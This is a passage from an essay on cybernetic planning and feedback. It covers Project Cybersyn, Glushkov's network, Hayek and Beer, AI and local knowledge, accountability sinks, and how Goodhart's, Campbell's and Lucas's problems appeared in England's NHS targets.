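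Much of this never got beyond a trial. The telex network worked, and Cyberstride ran from 1972. According to Eden Medina's history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Cyberstride had reached about a quarter of the nationalised firms to some degree by May 1973, and those firms brought in about half of the sector's revenue. The simulator remained experimental. The operations room was a prototype that never came into regular use, and its screens showed hand-drawn slides.

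The best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to weaken the government and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where food and fuel were short, and which trucks were still running. They sent about 2,000 messages a day and used about 200 trucks to keep essential supplies moving during the strike by some 40,000 truck owners. Beer later quoted a minister who believed the government would have fallen without these tools.

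The minister may have been right about the telex machines. But the strike did not test Cyberstride or its alerts, because people did the useful work by reading messages and telephoning drivers, much as an army headquarters would. The strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. No one compared the firms in the network with similar firms outside it, and rapid inflation, shortages and American economic pressure would have made such a comparison hard to interpret. In September 1973 General Augusto Pinochet's coup overthrew Allende and ended the project. Cybersyn's two years of partial operation are too little evidence to prove that cybernetic planning works or that it fails.

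### Glushkov's network

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to calculate the best use of scarce resources, including what Lange would later call shadow prices. In the 1960s economists in Moscow wanted to base national planning on such methods. Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, had proposed in 1959 that civilian planners use military computers at night. The army rejected the idea, and he lost his post.

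Victor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kiev, proposed a national computer network in 1962. It was to link a centre in Moscow to about 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 local sites, so that planners could work with current figures from the whole country. Glushkov wanted to give planners much more detail than Beer did, since Beer wanted to send upwards only the problems that people below couldn't solve.

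The leadership never approved the full network. Cosmos Institute blames its cost, which it puts at more than a trillion dollars in today's money without giving a source. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on rivalry between ministries, which competed for control of the network and had reasons to withhold their figures. Both explanations could be true, since ministries would be reluctant to pay for a network that a rival controlled. During the 1970s many ministries and factories installed separate, often incompatible systems. The Soviet Union therefore never tested whether a national network could plan an economy well, but its experience shows that officials may refuse to share the information such a network needs.

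### What Hayek and Beer had in common

In 1960 Beer gave a talk at the University of Illinois about a fully automatic factory, and Hayek was in the audience. Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek had called his approach "a revelation". Hancock argues that Hayek, a free-market economist, and Beer, a socialist planner, shared a philosophy of knowledge and control. Both thought no one could fully know an economy, and that its order arises from many parts responding to one another.

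Beer took this idea to an extreme in his plan for a factory. He considered using a colony of animals as the brain that would make its business decisions. The colony would experience changes in the market as changes in its surroundings, and its response would determine what the factory did. Nobody would have to understand the market or the animals. To test this, he fed iron filings to water fleas and put their tank in a magnetic field, but the fleas excreted the filings faster than they swallowed them, and the experiment failed.

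Hayek also compared an economy to iron filings scattered on a sheet of paper over a magnet. We can predict the general pattern but not where each filing will end up. He thought governments could shape an economy in the same way, by setting the rules under which people act instead of directing their actions. Beer likewise wanted to adjust the conditions under which factories worked, and to step in only when a factory failed.

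The evidence for Hayek's enthusiasm is Beer's diary, and Hancock doesn't claim that either man influenced the other much. The resemblance still matters because they drew opposite political conclusions from similar ideas. Hayek wanted to protect markets from democratic interference, while Beer believed that a self-organising system could learn to produce socialist results. So the choice between markets and planning depends not only on how little planners know, but also on who sets the aims, who owns the factories and who bears the consequences of mistakes.

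### Can machine learning capture local knowledge?

Large companies now plan with far more data than Beer had, and some socialists ask why states couldn't do the same. Morozov (2019), in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, thinks that digital "feedback infrastructure" could help the left find better ways than prices and competition to discover what people want and match production to it. Such feedback can include preferences that a price, as a single number, leaves out. The ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, for example, lets passengers say how talkative a driver they would like. But when there are too few quiet drivers, the data don't show who should go without, because passengers don't have to give anything up to tick a box, as they do when they pay a price.

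Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI could overturn Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. The managers put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard they try depends on what they expect to gain, which depends on who owns the cafés.

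Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α the share of its ordinary value that she could earn without headquarters. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés. If she owns hers, it is 1/6 + α/2, since she could walk away and run it alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

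λ > 1 + 3α

It always gives headquarters at least as strong an incentive as local ownership does, so this condition is enough to make it more productive. If a manager could earn a fifth of the value on her own (α = 0.2), joint direction has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 percent.

Hayek's argument enters when the manager's knowledge can't leave her head. Headquarters can then do nothing with a café whose manager is absent, even if it owns the ovens, and local ownership is always better. If AI can copy what she knows, the condition above applies again. AI also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. With N cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes

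λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, joint direction has to make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987. These examples are good evidence about how firms organise themselves, but only weak evidence that a state could plan without markets, because both companies still bought supplies at market prices and lost customers to rivals when they made bad decisions.

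Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that the model supports such sweeping conclusions about socialism. He adds that AI could just as well spread power. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. A café owner who could get that knowledge from an AI system might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but think centralisation will still prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. Acemoglu (2023) shares their worry about concentration, since much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. However, he doubts that a language model could handle the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind.

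Other critics dispute the assumption that AI can copy what local managers know. In *Context Engineering*, Walker, who builds AI systems for lawyers, objects that the model treats copying as complete and effortless. He describes a young company that accepted risky contract terms for three years to win customers. An AI system trained on all its contracts would learn that such terms were normal. Someone who was there would have to tell it which contracts to ignore, and keep doing so as the business changed. The Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something. A record of their meeting may include the words and the accounts but leave out the handshake, because someone had already decided what was worth recording.

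Even so, the recorded traces are sometimes enough. Cars now drive themselves, though Polanyi thought that no theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, customer-support workers who used an AI assistant trained on past conversations resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer workers gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best workers did, and the most experienced gained little. But the company had recorded every conversation and could tell which ones solved the customer's problem. A bank manager's hunches rarely leave such a complete record, and it may take years to find out whether a loan was a mistake. Machine learning should therefore capture skill best where the same task recurs often and its results appear quickly, which is also where ordinary feedback works well.

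*The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* (The Daily Economy, 2025) raises an objection that better records would not answer. It argues that the data planners need don't exist until people buy and sell, because people work out what something is worth to them by deciding what to give up for it. Thinking Machines, an AI company, also cited Hayek against pooling knowledge in a central intelligence, according to a newspaper report that DBx (2026) quotes approvingly on the blog Cafe Hayek. The objection is strong against a computer that calculates everything in advance, but weaker against Lange's original scheme, in which households do buy shoes at the announced price. His scheme still lacks a market in factories and machines, where people who disagree about the future would bet their own money on it.

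The Cosmos Institute's best example of such a bet is the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. No data on past purchases could have revealed a demand that the product itself helped to create. Yet Sony was a large organisation with plans and budgets, and it discovered this demand by letting someone act against the data. A planning board could allow that too, but it would still have to answer Hayek's 1935 question of how long a manager who keeps losing may go on betting with public money.

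## Who chooses the target, and who decides what counts as an error?

Lange's planning board could recognise an error easily, because a shortage of shoes can be counted. Public services often have no such obvious measure of error. Suppose a hospital meets its ten-week target for replacing a woman's hip, then sends her home to a fourth-floor flat with no lift, where she can't get out to buy food. The managers' report shows no error, but the woman thinks the hospital has failed her. Whether she is right depends on what the hospital is for, and nobody can settle that by measuring waiting times.

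### Changing the action or changing the goal

If the wait rises to thirteen weeks and the managers try evening sessions instead of Saturday ones, they change what they do but keep the target. In *What Is an Organization That It May Learn*, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön call this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also change the values by which they judge the result. The managers might decide that the hospital should aim to help patients live independently again, and that the wait matters only as part of that aim. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) compares double-loop learning to a thermostat that questions its order to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

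Argyris and Schön borrowed the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning from Ashby, but the two loops in his homeostat don't quite match theirs. The homeostat's outer loop replaces a failed rule but leaves the bounds as Ashby set them, so by Argyris and Schön's definition this is still single-loop learning.

Their main example is a chemical firm that set up a research division to increase its sales and earnings. The division developed new technologies, but to exploit some of them the firm might have had to make consumer products instead of the intermediate materials it was used to making. That would have meant new kinds of marketing, shorter product lives and a less predictable business, and the managers valued predictability as well as growth. The better the research went, the worse this conflict became, so the managers could not correct the problem by making the division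 more efficient.

The managers could look for research that suited the existing business, which would be a single-loop solution after all. They could agree on how much predictability to give up for how much growth. Or they could ask why they wanted so much growth, and who needed the business to be predictable. But if the chief executive overruled the opponents of research, Argyris and Schön would not call the result learning, because neither side would understand the conflict any better.

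They also warn that learning can serve terrible ends, as when Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy became more efficient at sending people to the gas chambers. They argue that only double-loop learning lets an organisation address whether its values are desirable, though the values it then adopts may also be bad.

Organisations often avoid such questions even when they have good information. Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers treated their dealings with one another as contests to win. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. He doubted it but helped them get technical advice. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new financial system. The managers who had most opposed discussing their rivalry admitted that the system had made it less likely that anyone could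 deal with it.

Argyris argues that people readily correct an error when everyone concerned knows about it and correcting it threatens nobody much. They tend to hide an error when discovering it would expose somebody or correcting it would break the organisation's norms, and then they hide that they are hiding it. He reports finding this pattern in every organisation he and Schön had studied, a sweeping claim to rest on their own cases. He also admits that nobody had yet done the research needed to recommend a cure.

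### Norms that conflict

Geoffrey Vickers, an English lawyer who had helped run the National Coal Board, thought setting norms was a central part of governing. In *The Art of Judgment* (1965), he distinguished seeking goals from holding norms. People finish with a goal, such as building a hospital, when they reach it, but they try to maintain a norm, such as an adequate supply of nurses, indefinitely. According to notes on the book's first chapter by the blogger systemsjane (2013), Vickers argued that a purely goal-seeking person, the "purpose-ridden man", would be dissatisfied except for the brief moment of reaching each goal.

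A thermostat also has a norm, so having one doesn't by itself distinguish governing from feedback control. But a government has to apply many norms at once, and they conflict. Suppose a hospital's wait is thirteen weeks and should be ten. Each Saturday session shortens the wait by half a week and adds two hours to every nurse's monthly overtime, which should not exceed four hours. Six sessions would bring the wait down to ten weeks but raise overtime to twelve hours. Two sessions would keep overtime at four hours but leave the wait at twelve weeks.

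Between two and six sessions, the hospital trades a week of waiting for four hours of overtime per nurse. The managers should run all six if they think a week of waiting matters more than four hours of each nurse's time, and two if they think it matters less. They can't find out which matters more by measuring the two quantities, however precisely they do it.

Vickers called this kind of judgement appreciation. In a passage Belshaw quotes in *TB872*, Vickers says that past communication leaves people with an "appreciative system", which tacitly determines what they notice and how they value it. Managers who think of a hospital as a place that performs operations may never notice the fourth-floor flat. If the woman's complaint changes how they think, they will start to see errors in cases they had counted as successes.

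Vickers also thought that most policy-making aims to avoid threats. Policy-makers identify a threshold beyond which a system would change radically and often irreversibly, and try not to cross it, much as the homeostat tries to stay within its bounds. Thresholds can make agreement easier, because people who disagree about how long a wait should be may still agree that nobody should die while waiting. But they still have to decide which dangers deserve a threshold.

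### Whose purposes did Cybersyn serve?

In 1981 Ulrich asked who had chosen the targets and decided what counted as an error in Project Cybersyn, Beer's attempt to manage Chile's nationalised industry. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006), a defence of Beer, sets out Ulrich's criticism. Ulrich distinguished intrinsic control, the ability to stay stable without an outside controller, from intrinsic motivation, the responsibility for choosing one's own goals. He thought that an organisation run on Beer's viable system model would control itself to pursue goals that came from elsewhere. Cybersyn's built-in purpose, he wrote, was "a one-sided efficiency of production", and it helped workers only to become better tools. He granted that the government was pursuing democratic socialism, but thought the system was closer to "managerial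 fascism".

Cybersyn's choice of figures gives Ulrich some support. The engineers included absenteeism, so a mill could show an error when weavers stayed home. If the weavers had chosen the figures, they might have included noise or injuries, and a mill producing plenty of cloth could have set off an alert.

John Adams had gone further in 1973, calling Beer's scheme a computerised "model of a tyranny" that would work for a slave and master as well as for a worker and minister. This was partly unfair. According to rhatto's notes on *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina's history of Cybersyn, she distinguishes Beer's work from the American military research that led to computer systems for top-down command. But Adams had found a real gap in Beer's argument. Beer had written that liberty must be "a computable function of effectiveness" for any system "whose objectives are known". Adams replied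 that the crisis in Chile was about who should control the country, so its objectives were in dispute.

When truck owners went on strike in 1972, the officials at the telex machines treated the strike as a disturbance and corrected for it by finding other trucks. The truck owners meant it as an objection to the government. An official whose task is to keep food moving has to find other trucks whether a strike or a snowstorm has closed the road, but a strike, unlike a snowstorm, also gives him information about the target.

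Thomas replies that Ulrich considers only part of what freedom means. Following the philosopher A. J. Ayer, Thomas asks how easily people can get what they want within their range of options, how wide that range is, and who sets its limits. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher production could have given such people options they had never had, no matter who chose the targets.

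On who sets the limits, Thomas says that Beer's model is value-free, like a law of nature, and isn't responsible for how people use it. He judges Allende's government in Chile by the philosopher Karl Popper's test of whether a majority can change its government without bloodshed. Because Allende lost three presidential elections before winning one, Thomas concludes that Allende believed in the institutions that made such changes possible.

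This is a reasonable defence of Allende, but making it means accepting most of Ulrich's criticism of the model. If the model contains no values, its purposes have to come from somewhere else, and voting for a president every six years gives a weaver very little say over what her mill measures.

### Complaints that change nothing

In Beer's model, the fifth function decides what an organisation is for. The economist Dan Davies illustrates the functions with an Elton John cover band, an example that Brad DeLong repeats in a review for Project Syndicate. The musicians, conductor, tour manager and artistic director carry out the first four functions, and Elton John, who is outside the band, provides the fifth. The musicians can keep getting better at playing his songs, but if they want to play their own, they need a different idea of what the band is for.

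Beer wanted people to have more say. In a lecture quoted in P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer's Organizational Cybernetics*, he called for the system that curbs liberty to be redesigned "to produce freedom as an output". In Chile, as Allende had said, the fifth function was supposed to belong to the people. But millions of people can't sit in an operations room, so they need another way to change the targets.

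In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies uses Beer's ideas to explain why complaints so often fail to do this. He calls an arrangement an accountability sink if it keeps the reactions of people affected by a decision from changing the system that made it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company where a senior manager cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but the guest has no way to tell the manager what went wrong. The manager's own feedback loop may be working perfectly, because costs are falling as intended, but the manager has no information about whether this saving was a good target.

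A rule book can have the same effect. *Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, retells one of Davies's cases. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on a flight from Beijing without import papers. The airline could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could send them back, so airport staff threw them all into an industrial shredder.

However, rules without exceptions have some advantages, such as making it harder for an official to waive import papers in return for a bribe. So giving the person at the desk more discretion isn't always the remedy. The airport could have kept its rule but given somebody the job of hearing when it was about to produce an absurd result, and the power to stop it.

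### The Colorado River

Even when officials hear a complaint, they may have reasons to ignore it. The political scientist Margaret Levi makes this objection to Davies in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* (2025). She welcomes his use of cybernetics but thinks he concentrates on communication and neglects power.

Her example is the Colorado River. After the Homestead Act of 1862, the American government gave settlers in the dry Southwest plots sized for farming in the wetter, more fertile Midwest. Most of the settlers failed, and wealthier farmers took over the land. In 1922 the states agreed on the Colorado River Compact, which formalised their competition for water but ended up intensifying it. Mexico took part in the bargaining until the others excluded it. Powerful farmers and cities pressed for expensive dams, and infighting undermined joint efforts to save water. As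 evidence of the harm accumulated, scientists and local people objected, but the regional authorities, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation did not change their approach, and the river basin was eventually drained.

The system may have worked well for the most influential users, since they got their water and their dams. The people who set the targets did not count the loss of a small farm or a stretch of river as an error, so another report about it would probably have changed little.

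Levi accepts that a poor understanding of aquifers may have misled officials at first, and that Davies's framework explains some of their resistance to later evidence. She relies on a single case, from Marc Reisner's book *Cadillac Desert*, and one case can't show how often power matters more than poor communication. But Davies still needs an answer to this case, because better channels for complaints would not have given small farmers more influence over the authorities.

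Levi adds that officials who do listen will hear conflicting demands, so they also need criteria and methods for choosing between them. If a farmer and a city each say they get too little water, both may be right. When the river can't supply both, officials can't tell from a gauge whose shortage they should correct.

### Votes, lawsuits and protests

Majority voting may never settle on a target. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, noticed that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about what should come first when the river runs low.

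| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Farms | Cities | Fish |
| City residents | Cities | Fish | Farms |
| Fishers | Fish | Farms | Cities |

Farmers, fishers and city residents each make up a third of the voters. Farmers and fishers prefer farms to cities, farmers and city residents prefer cities to fish, and city residents and fishers prefer fish to farms. Whatever the current priority is, two-thirds of the voters would replace it with another. The outcome then depends on who decides which proposals come to a vote and when the voting stops.

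Elections are better at removing rulers than at setting targets. In Ashby's terms, a voter who chooses among four parties sends the government 2 bits of information every four years, far too little to identify which of its thousands of targets is wrong. But politicians can't ignore the result as easily as a hotel company can ignore a guest, because they may lose their jobs. Popper thought political theorists should ask how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, instead of asking who ought to rule.

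A lawsuit can carry much more detail. The woman in the fourth-floor flat could describe exactly what happened to her, and a court could order the hospital to change how it discharges patients. But she has to show that the hospital broke a law, so courts mostly correct errors that the law already recognises in some form. Fear of being sued can also create accountability sinks. Levi cites the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka, who says this fear often leads to regulations that insulate officials from reprisals and from feedback of all kinds.

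Protesters can draw attention to an error that nobody in government has thought of, because they don't need a party that shares their concern or a law that recognises it. But a government can wait for them to go home. Protest also works best for people who can stop something that others need. Chile's truck owners could threaten the country's food supply, but a patient recovering from a hip operation has little leverage.

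Some organisations try to make room for objections before they reach that point. In *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, Fox (2023) uses case studies of five groups, including a workers' cooperative and an ecovillage, to argue that organisations using Beer's methods need "spaces of dissent", where members can disagree openly instead of always working towards consensus. He also warns about "knowledge priesthoods", members who master Beer's technical language and can gain power over those who don't. Fox acknowledges that the groups he studied were small. A state would find it harder to give everyone a place to object, and could more easily ignore their objections.

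### Does a loop for setting targets end the regress?

Another of Beer's critics, Patrick Rivett, asked in 1977, "Who controls the controller?" A ministry can revise the hospital's target, and voters can replace the ministers. But each of these feedback loops needs its own standard. Voters who punish a government for long waits have decided that waits matter more than, say, lower taxes, and someone can ask whether they are right. Adding a loop to revise the voters' standards would raise the same question about the new loop's standard.

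Argyris saw a practical version of this in firms. Managers set up units to check quality, and the units soon had quality problems of their own, which they tried to hide. Argyris and Schön also describe a kind of learning that improves an organisation's single-loop and double-loop learning. It may well be useful, but people still have to judge what counts as an improvement.

Ashby's essential variables must stay within bounds for an animal to survive, and Beer's model describes what keeps an organisation viable. But survival still needs to be justified as a target, because an organisation can survive by doing harm. A hospital, for example, could protect its budget and reputation by turning away the patients who are hardest to treat.

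A higher loop can be worth having even if it leaves the final question open. Voters can dismiss a health minister who lets patients die on a waiting list even if they disagree about the purpose of medicine or the right length of wait. They only need to agree that the minister's failure was bad enough. Popper's test is therefore easier to meet than a demand that the people choose every target.

The loops may also form a circle instead of a ladder. Glanville (2024), in *The purpose of cybernetics*, recalls the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between the cybernetics of observed systems and the cybernetics of observing systems. In the second kind, the person who chooses what to measure is part of the system. Patients help elect the government that sets the hospital's target, and what happens to them in hospital affects how they vote next time. Vickers (1973), in *Values, norms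 and policies*, similarly thought individuals help reshape the norms of their time, though only partly consciously. If targets come about this way, nobody is at the top and the series of controllers need not be endless.

A feedback loop can work well for everyone in it and still harm people outside. Mexican farmers lived with the results of American officials' decisions about the Colorado River but could not vote those officials out. People who are not yet born will need water too, and they can't complain until it is gone. If the people inside the loop respond only to errors that hurt them, they may never correct one that hurts only outsiders. Someone among them has to argue that the outsiders' losses should count, and the rest have to decide whether the argument is good.

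## What happens when people adapt to being measured?

Even a target that everybody accepts can fail once people's jobs depend on it, because people, unlike a room with a thermostat, can manipulate the measurement. A hospital manager who could lose her job over a long wait can report a shorter one by treating patients sooner, taking nurses away from work that nobody counts, or having the clerks change the records. The ministry may see the same figure in each case.

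In the mid-1970s two economists and a psychologist described what can happen when governments rely on such figures. Their arguments concern different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others, though people now often treat the arguments as a single law.

### Goodhart's law

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public wanted to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that officials could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending in 1971.

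The relationship broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*. He thinks this happened mainly because banks, free of the old limits, competed for large deposits by offering much higher interest rates. At times some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Broad money, the measure that includes such deposits, grew far faster than expected from incomes and interest rates. A narrower measure still followed its old pattern, but the Bank had chosen broad money as its main guide.

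Similar relationships failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the failure was nearly always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly named a law after himself. Under this law, a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (*Goodhart's Law*, 2018, a repost of his own passage). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law isn't about coincidences. The regularity may be genuine, but it depends on institutions that can change.

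Margaret Thatcher's government made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its economic strategy in 1980. When it removed the last controls on bank deposits that summer, broad money grew by nearly 5 percent in a month, more than double the Bank of England's forecast. It kept growing fast for years, yet inflation fell at about the rate the government wanted. If ministers had followed the target, they would have raised interest rates further during a recession.

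### Campbell's law

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with pressure on the people who produce the figures. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it describes.

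His evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, includes American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, so those who confessed to the most burglaries got the lightest sentences. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that many of these confessions were false. These practices made the statistics less accurate and punishment less just.

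Campbell also compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and few against a false census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census.

### The Lucas critique

Officials can also go wrong with an accurate measure and honest clerks, as Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued. One of his examples concerns inflation and output. He supposed that firms produce more when the price of their own goods rises relative to other prices. A firm that sees its price go up can't tell at once how much of the rise is general inflation, so it produces somewhat more whenever inflation is higher than it expected. In simplified form:

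output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5, with output measured in percent, and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years. Statisticians will find that output is 1 percent above normal in years when inflation happens to reach 4 percent. A government that wants the extra output might aim for 4 percent inflation every year. But once firms expect 4 percent, the term in brackets is zero, and output returns to normal with inflation twice as high as before.

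The value of s can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what firms expected. If the two variances are equal, this fraction is one half. If a government's attempts to surprise firms triple σ², the fraction falls to one quarter, and each surprise has half its former effect. The householder with the numbered dial didn't know how strong her heater was, but at least it didn't get weaker because she had started to rely on it.

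Expectations can also make a policy stronger. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might have about seven times the immediate effect if firms expect it to end soon rather than last. In a more realistic case, where the credit lasts one year on average and then disappears for five, the effect is about 4.5 times as large as that of a permanent credit. An economist who measured the effect of a permanent credit would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

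A hospital can have all of these problems. Suppose well-run hospitals have always had both short waits and few infections, so a ministry treats a short wait as a sign of good care. If it then rewards short waits, managers may pay for extra operating sessions by employing fewer cleaners. Waits get shorter but no longer indicate few infections, which is Goodhart's problem. Campbell's problem arises if clerks falsify the waiting figures by removing patients from the list without treating them.

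Lucas's problem arises if the ministry once gave emergency money to hospitals with long waits, found that this cut waits by two weeks, and now promises the money to every hospital whose wait reaches thirteen weeks. The manager of a hospital with a twelve-week wait then has a reason to let it grow. Every figure is correct, but the ministry's estimate of the money's effect comes from a time when no hospital expected it.

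### Rewarding one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how an accurate measure can draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. In their model, a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure some better than others, and effort spent on one task makes effort on another harder. If the employer rewards the measurable task, the worker shifts effort from the other tasks to that one.

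Suppose a surgeon works ten hours a day. Each operation takes an hour, and she spends the remaining time on aftercare, divided equally among that day's patients. The benefit of each operation is proportional to the square root of the aftercare the patient receives, so four times as much aftercare doubles the benefit. Her hospital can count operations but can't observe aftercare.

Without a bonus she does three operations a day. A fourth would be £10 worth of trouble to her, a fifth £20, a sixth £30, and so on. She does an extra operation whenever the bonus is worth more than the trouble.

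| Bonus per operation | Operations | Aftercare per patient | Total benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 140 minutes | 4.6 |
| £25 | 5 | 60 minutes | 5.0 |
| £45 | 7 | 26 minutes | 4.6 |
| £65 | 9 | 7 minutes | 3.0 |

A small bonus helps because the surgeon was doing too few operations. Larger bonuses keep raising the number of operations while the benefit falls. At £65, she does three times as many operations as she did without a bonus, but the total benefit is about a third lower.

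The hospital can't tell from its count that it should have stopped at £25. If its target is nine operations a day, it is still two short when the bonus is £45, so it raises the bonus again. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with weak rewards, or with a plain salary, when important work isn't measured. The employer can also split the job, for instance by paying the surgeon per operation and having a salaried ward doctor do the aftercare.

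### Targets in the English health service

In the early 2000s Tony Blair's government attached strong rewards and penalties to health targets in England. Every year it awarded up to three stars to each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other local services). The ratings combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets counted most. The government published the results, and managers who did badly risked dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror" and examined what it achieved in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

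Measurement alone was evidently not enough to speed up the slowest ambulance trusts. From 1996, trusts had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 percent in time. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 percent.

Some of the improvement was false. If nobody alters the records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. At some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified journeys of eight to nine minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times in this way. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening. Some put fewer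 than 10 percent of emergency calls in that category, and others put more than 50 percent. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would have made the average response faster without false records but made responses slower for people in villages.

In 2002, 23 percent of patients in hospital emergency departments stayed longer than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were coming. In patient surveys, however, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose only from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that can hardly explain why fewer of them reported long stays in the later survey. The surveys therefore support a real improvement, though a much smaller one than hospitals reported.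 The National Audit Office also found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

In March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year to be admitted for a planned operation, compared with 10 percent of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Those countries had similar health services but no star ratings, so REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a summary of Bevan's research, stresses the value of comparing them with England.

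English hospitals had more reason than the others to falsify their lists, and some did. The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted theirs, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the extent of cheating is unknown. But if the 41 trusts were at all typical, cheating seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between England and the other countries.

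In a passage quoted by LSE, the journalist Nicholas Timmins had "no doubt" that targets and terror had worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times, which fell. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) also argues that the improvements were real. Bevan had spent three years on secondment at the inspectorate that published the 2003 ratings, so he knew the system well, but he was also not a complete outsider.

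Some of these gains made care worse for other patients. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which made those ambulances unavailable for other calls. Hospitals also had 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some met that limit by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

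Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital meets a target, the government can't tell whether care is good throughout, whether the hospital has neglected unmeasured work, or whether its figures are false. A provider may also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, general practitioners had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments any further ahead. In each case the reported error is zero, so a government relying on feedback has no reason to correct anything.

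### Hofstede's conditions

The Dutch organisational psychologist Geert Hofstede had criticised this way of managing in *The Poverty of Management Control Philosophy* (1978). He argued that a control loop works only when an organisation can set a standard from clear objectives, measure what it achieves, and use the difference between the two to correct the work. Routine industrial work often meets these conditions, but Hofstede thought that much other work does not, because people have to settle conflicting aims by negotiation and judgement. He expected attempts to force such work into a control loop to fail.

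Keeping the wait for a hip replacement near ten weeks comes close to meeting his conditions, because clerks can count weeks and managers can add operating sessions. The quality of surgery is harder to measure, because chance strongly affects a surgeon's annual figures. Bevan and Hood also report anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery.

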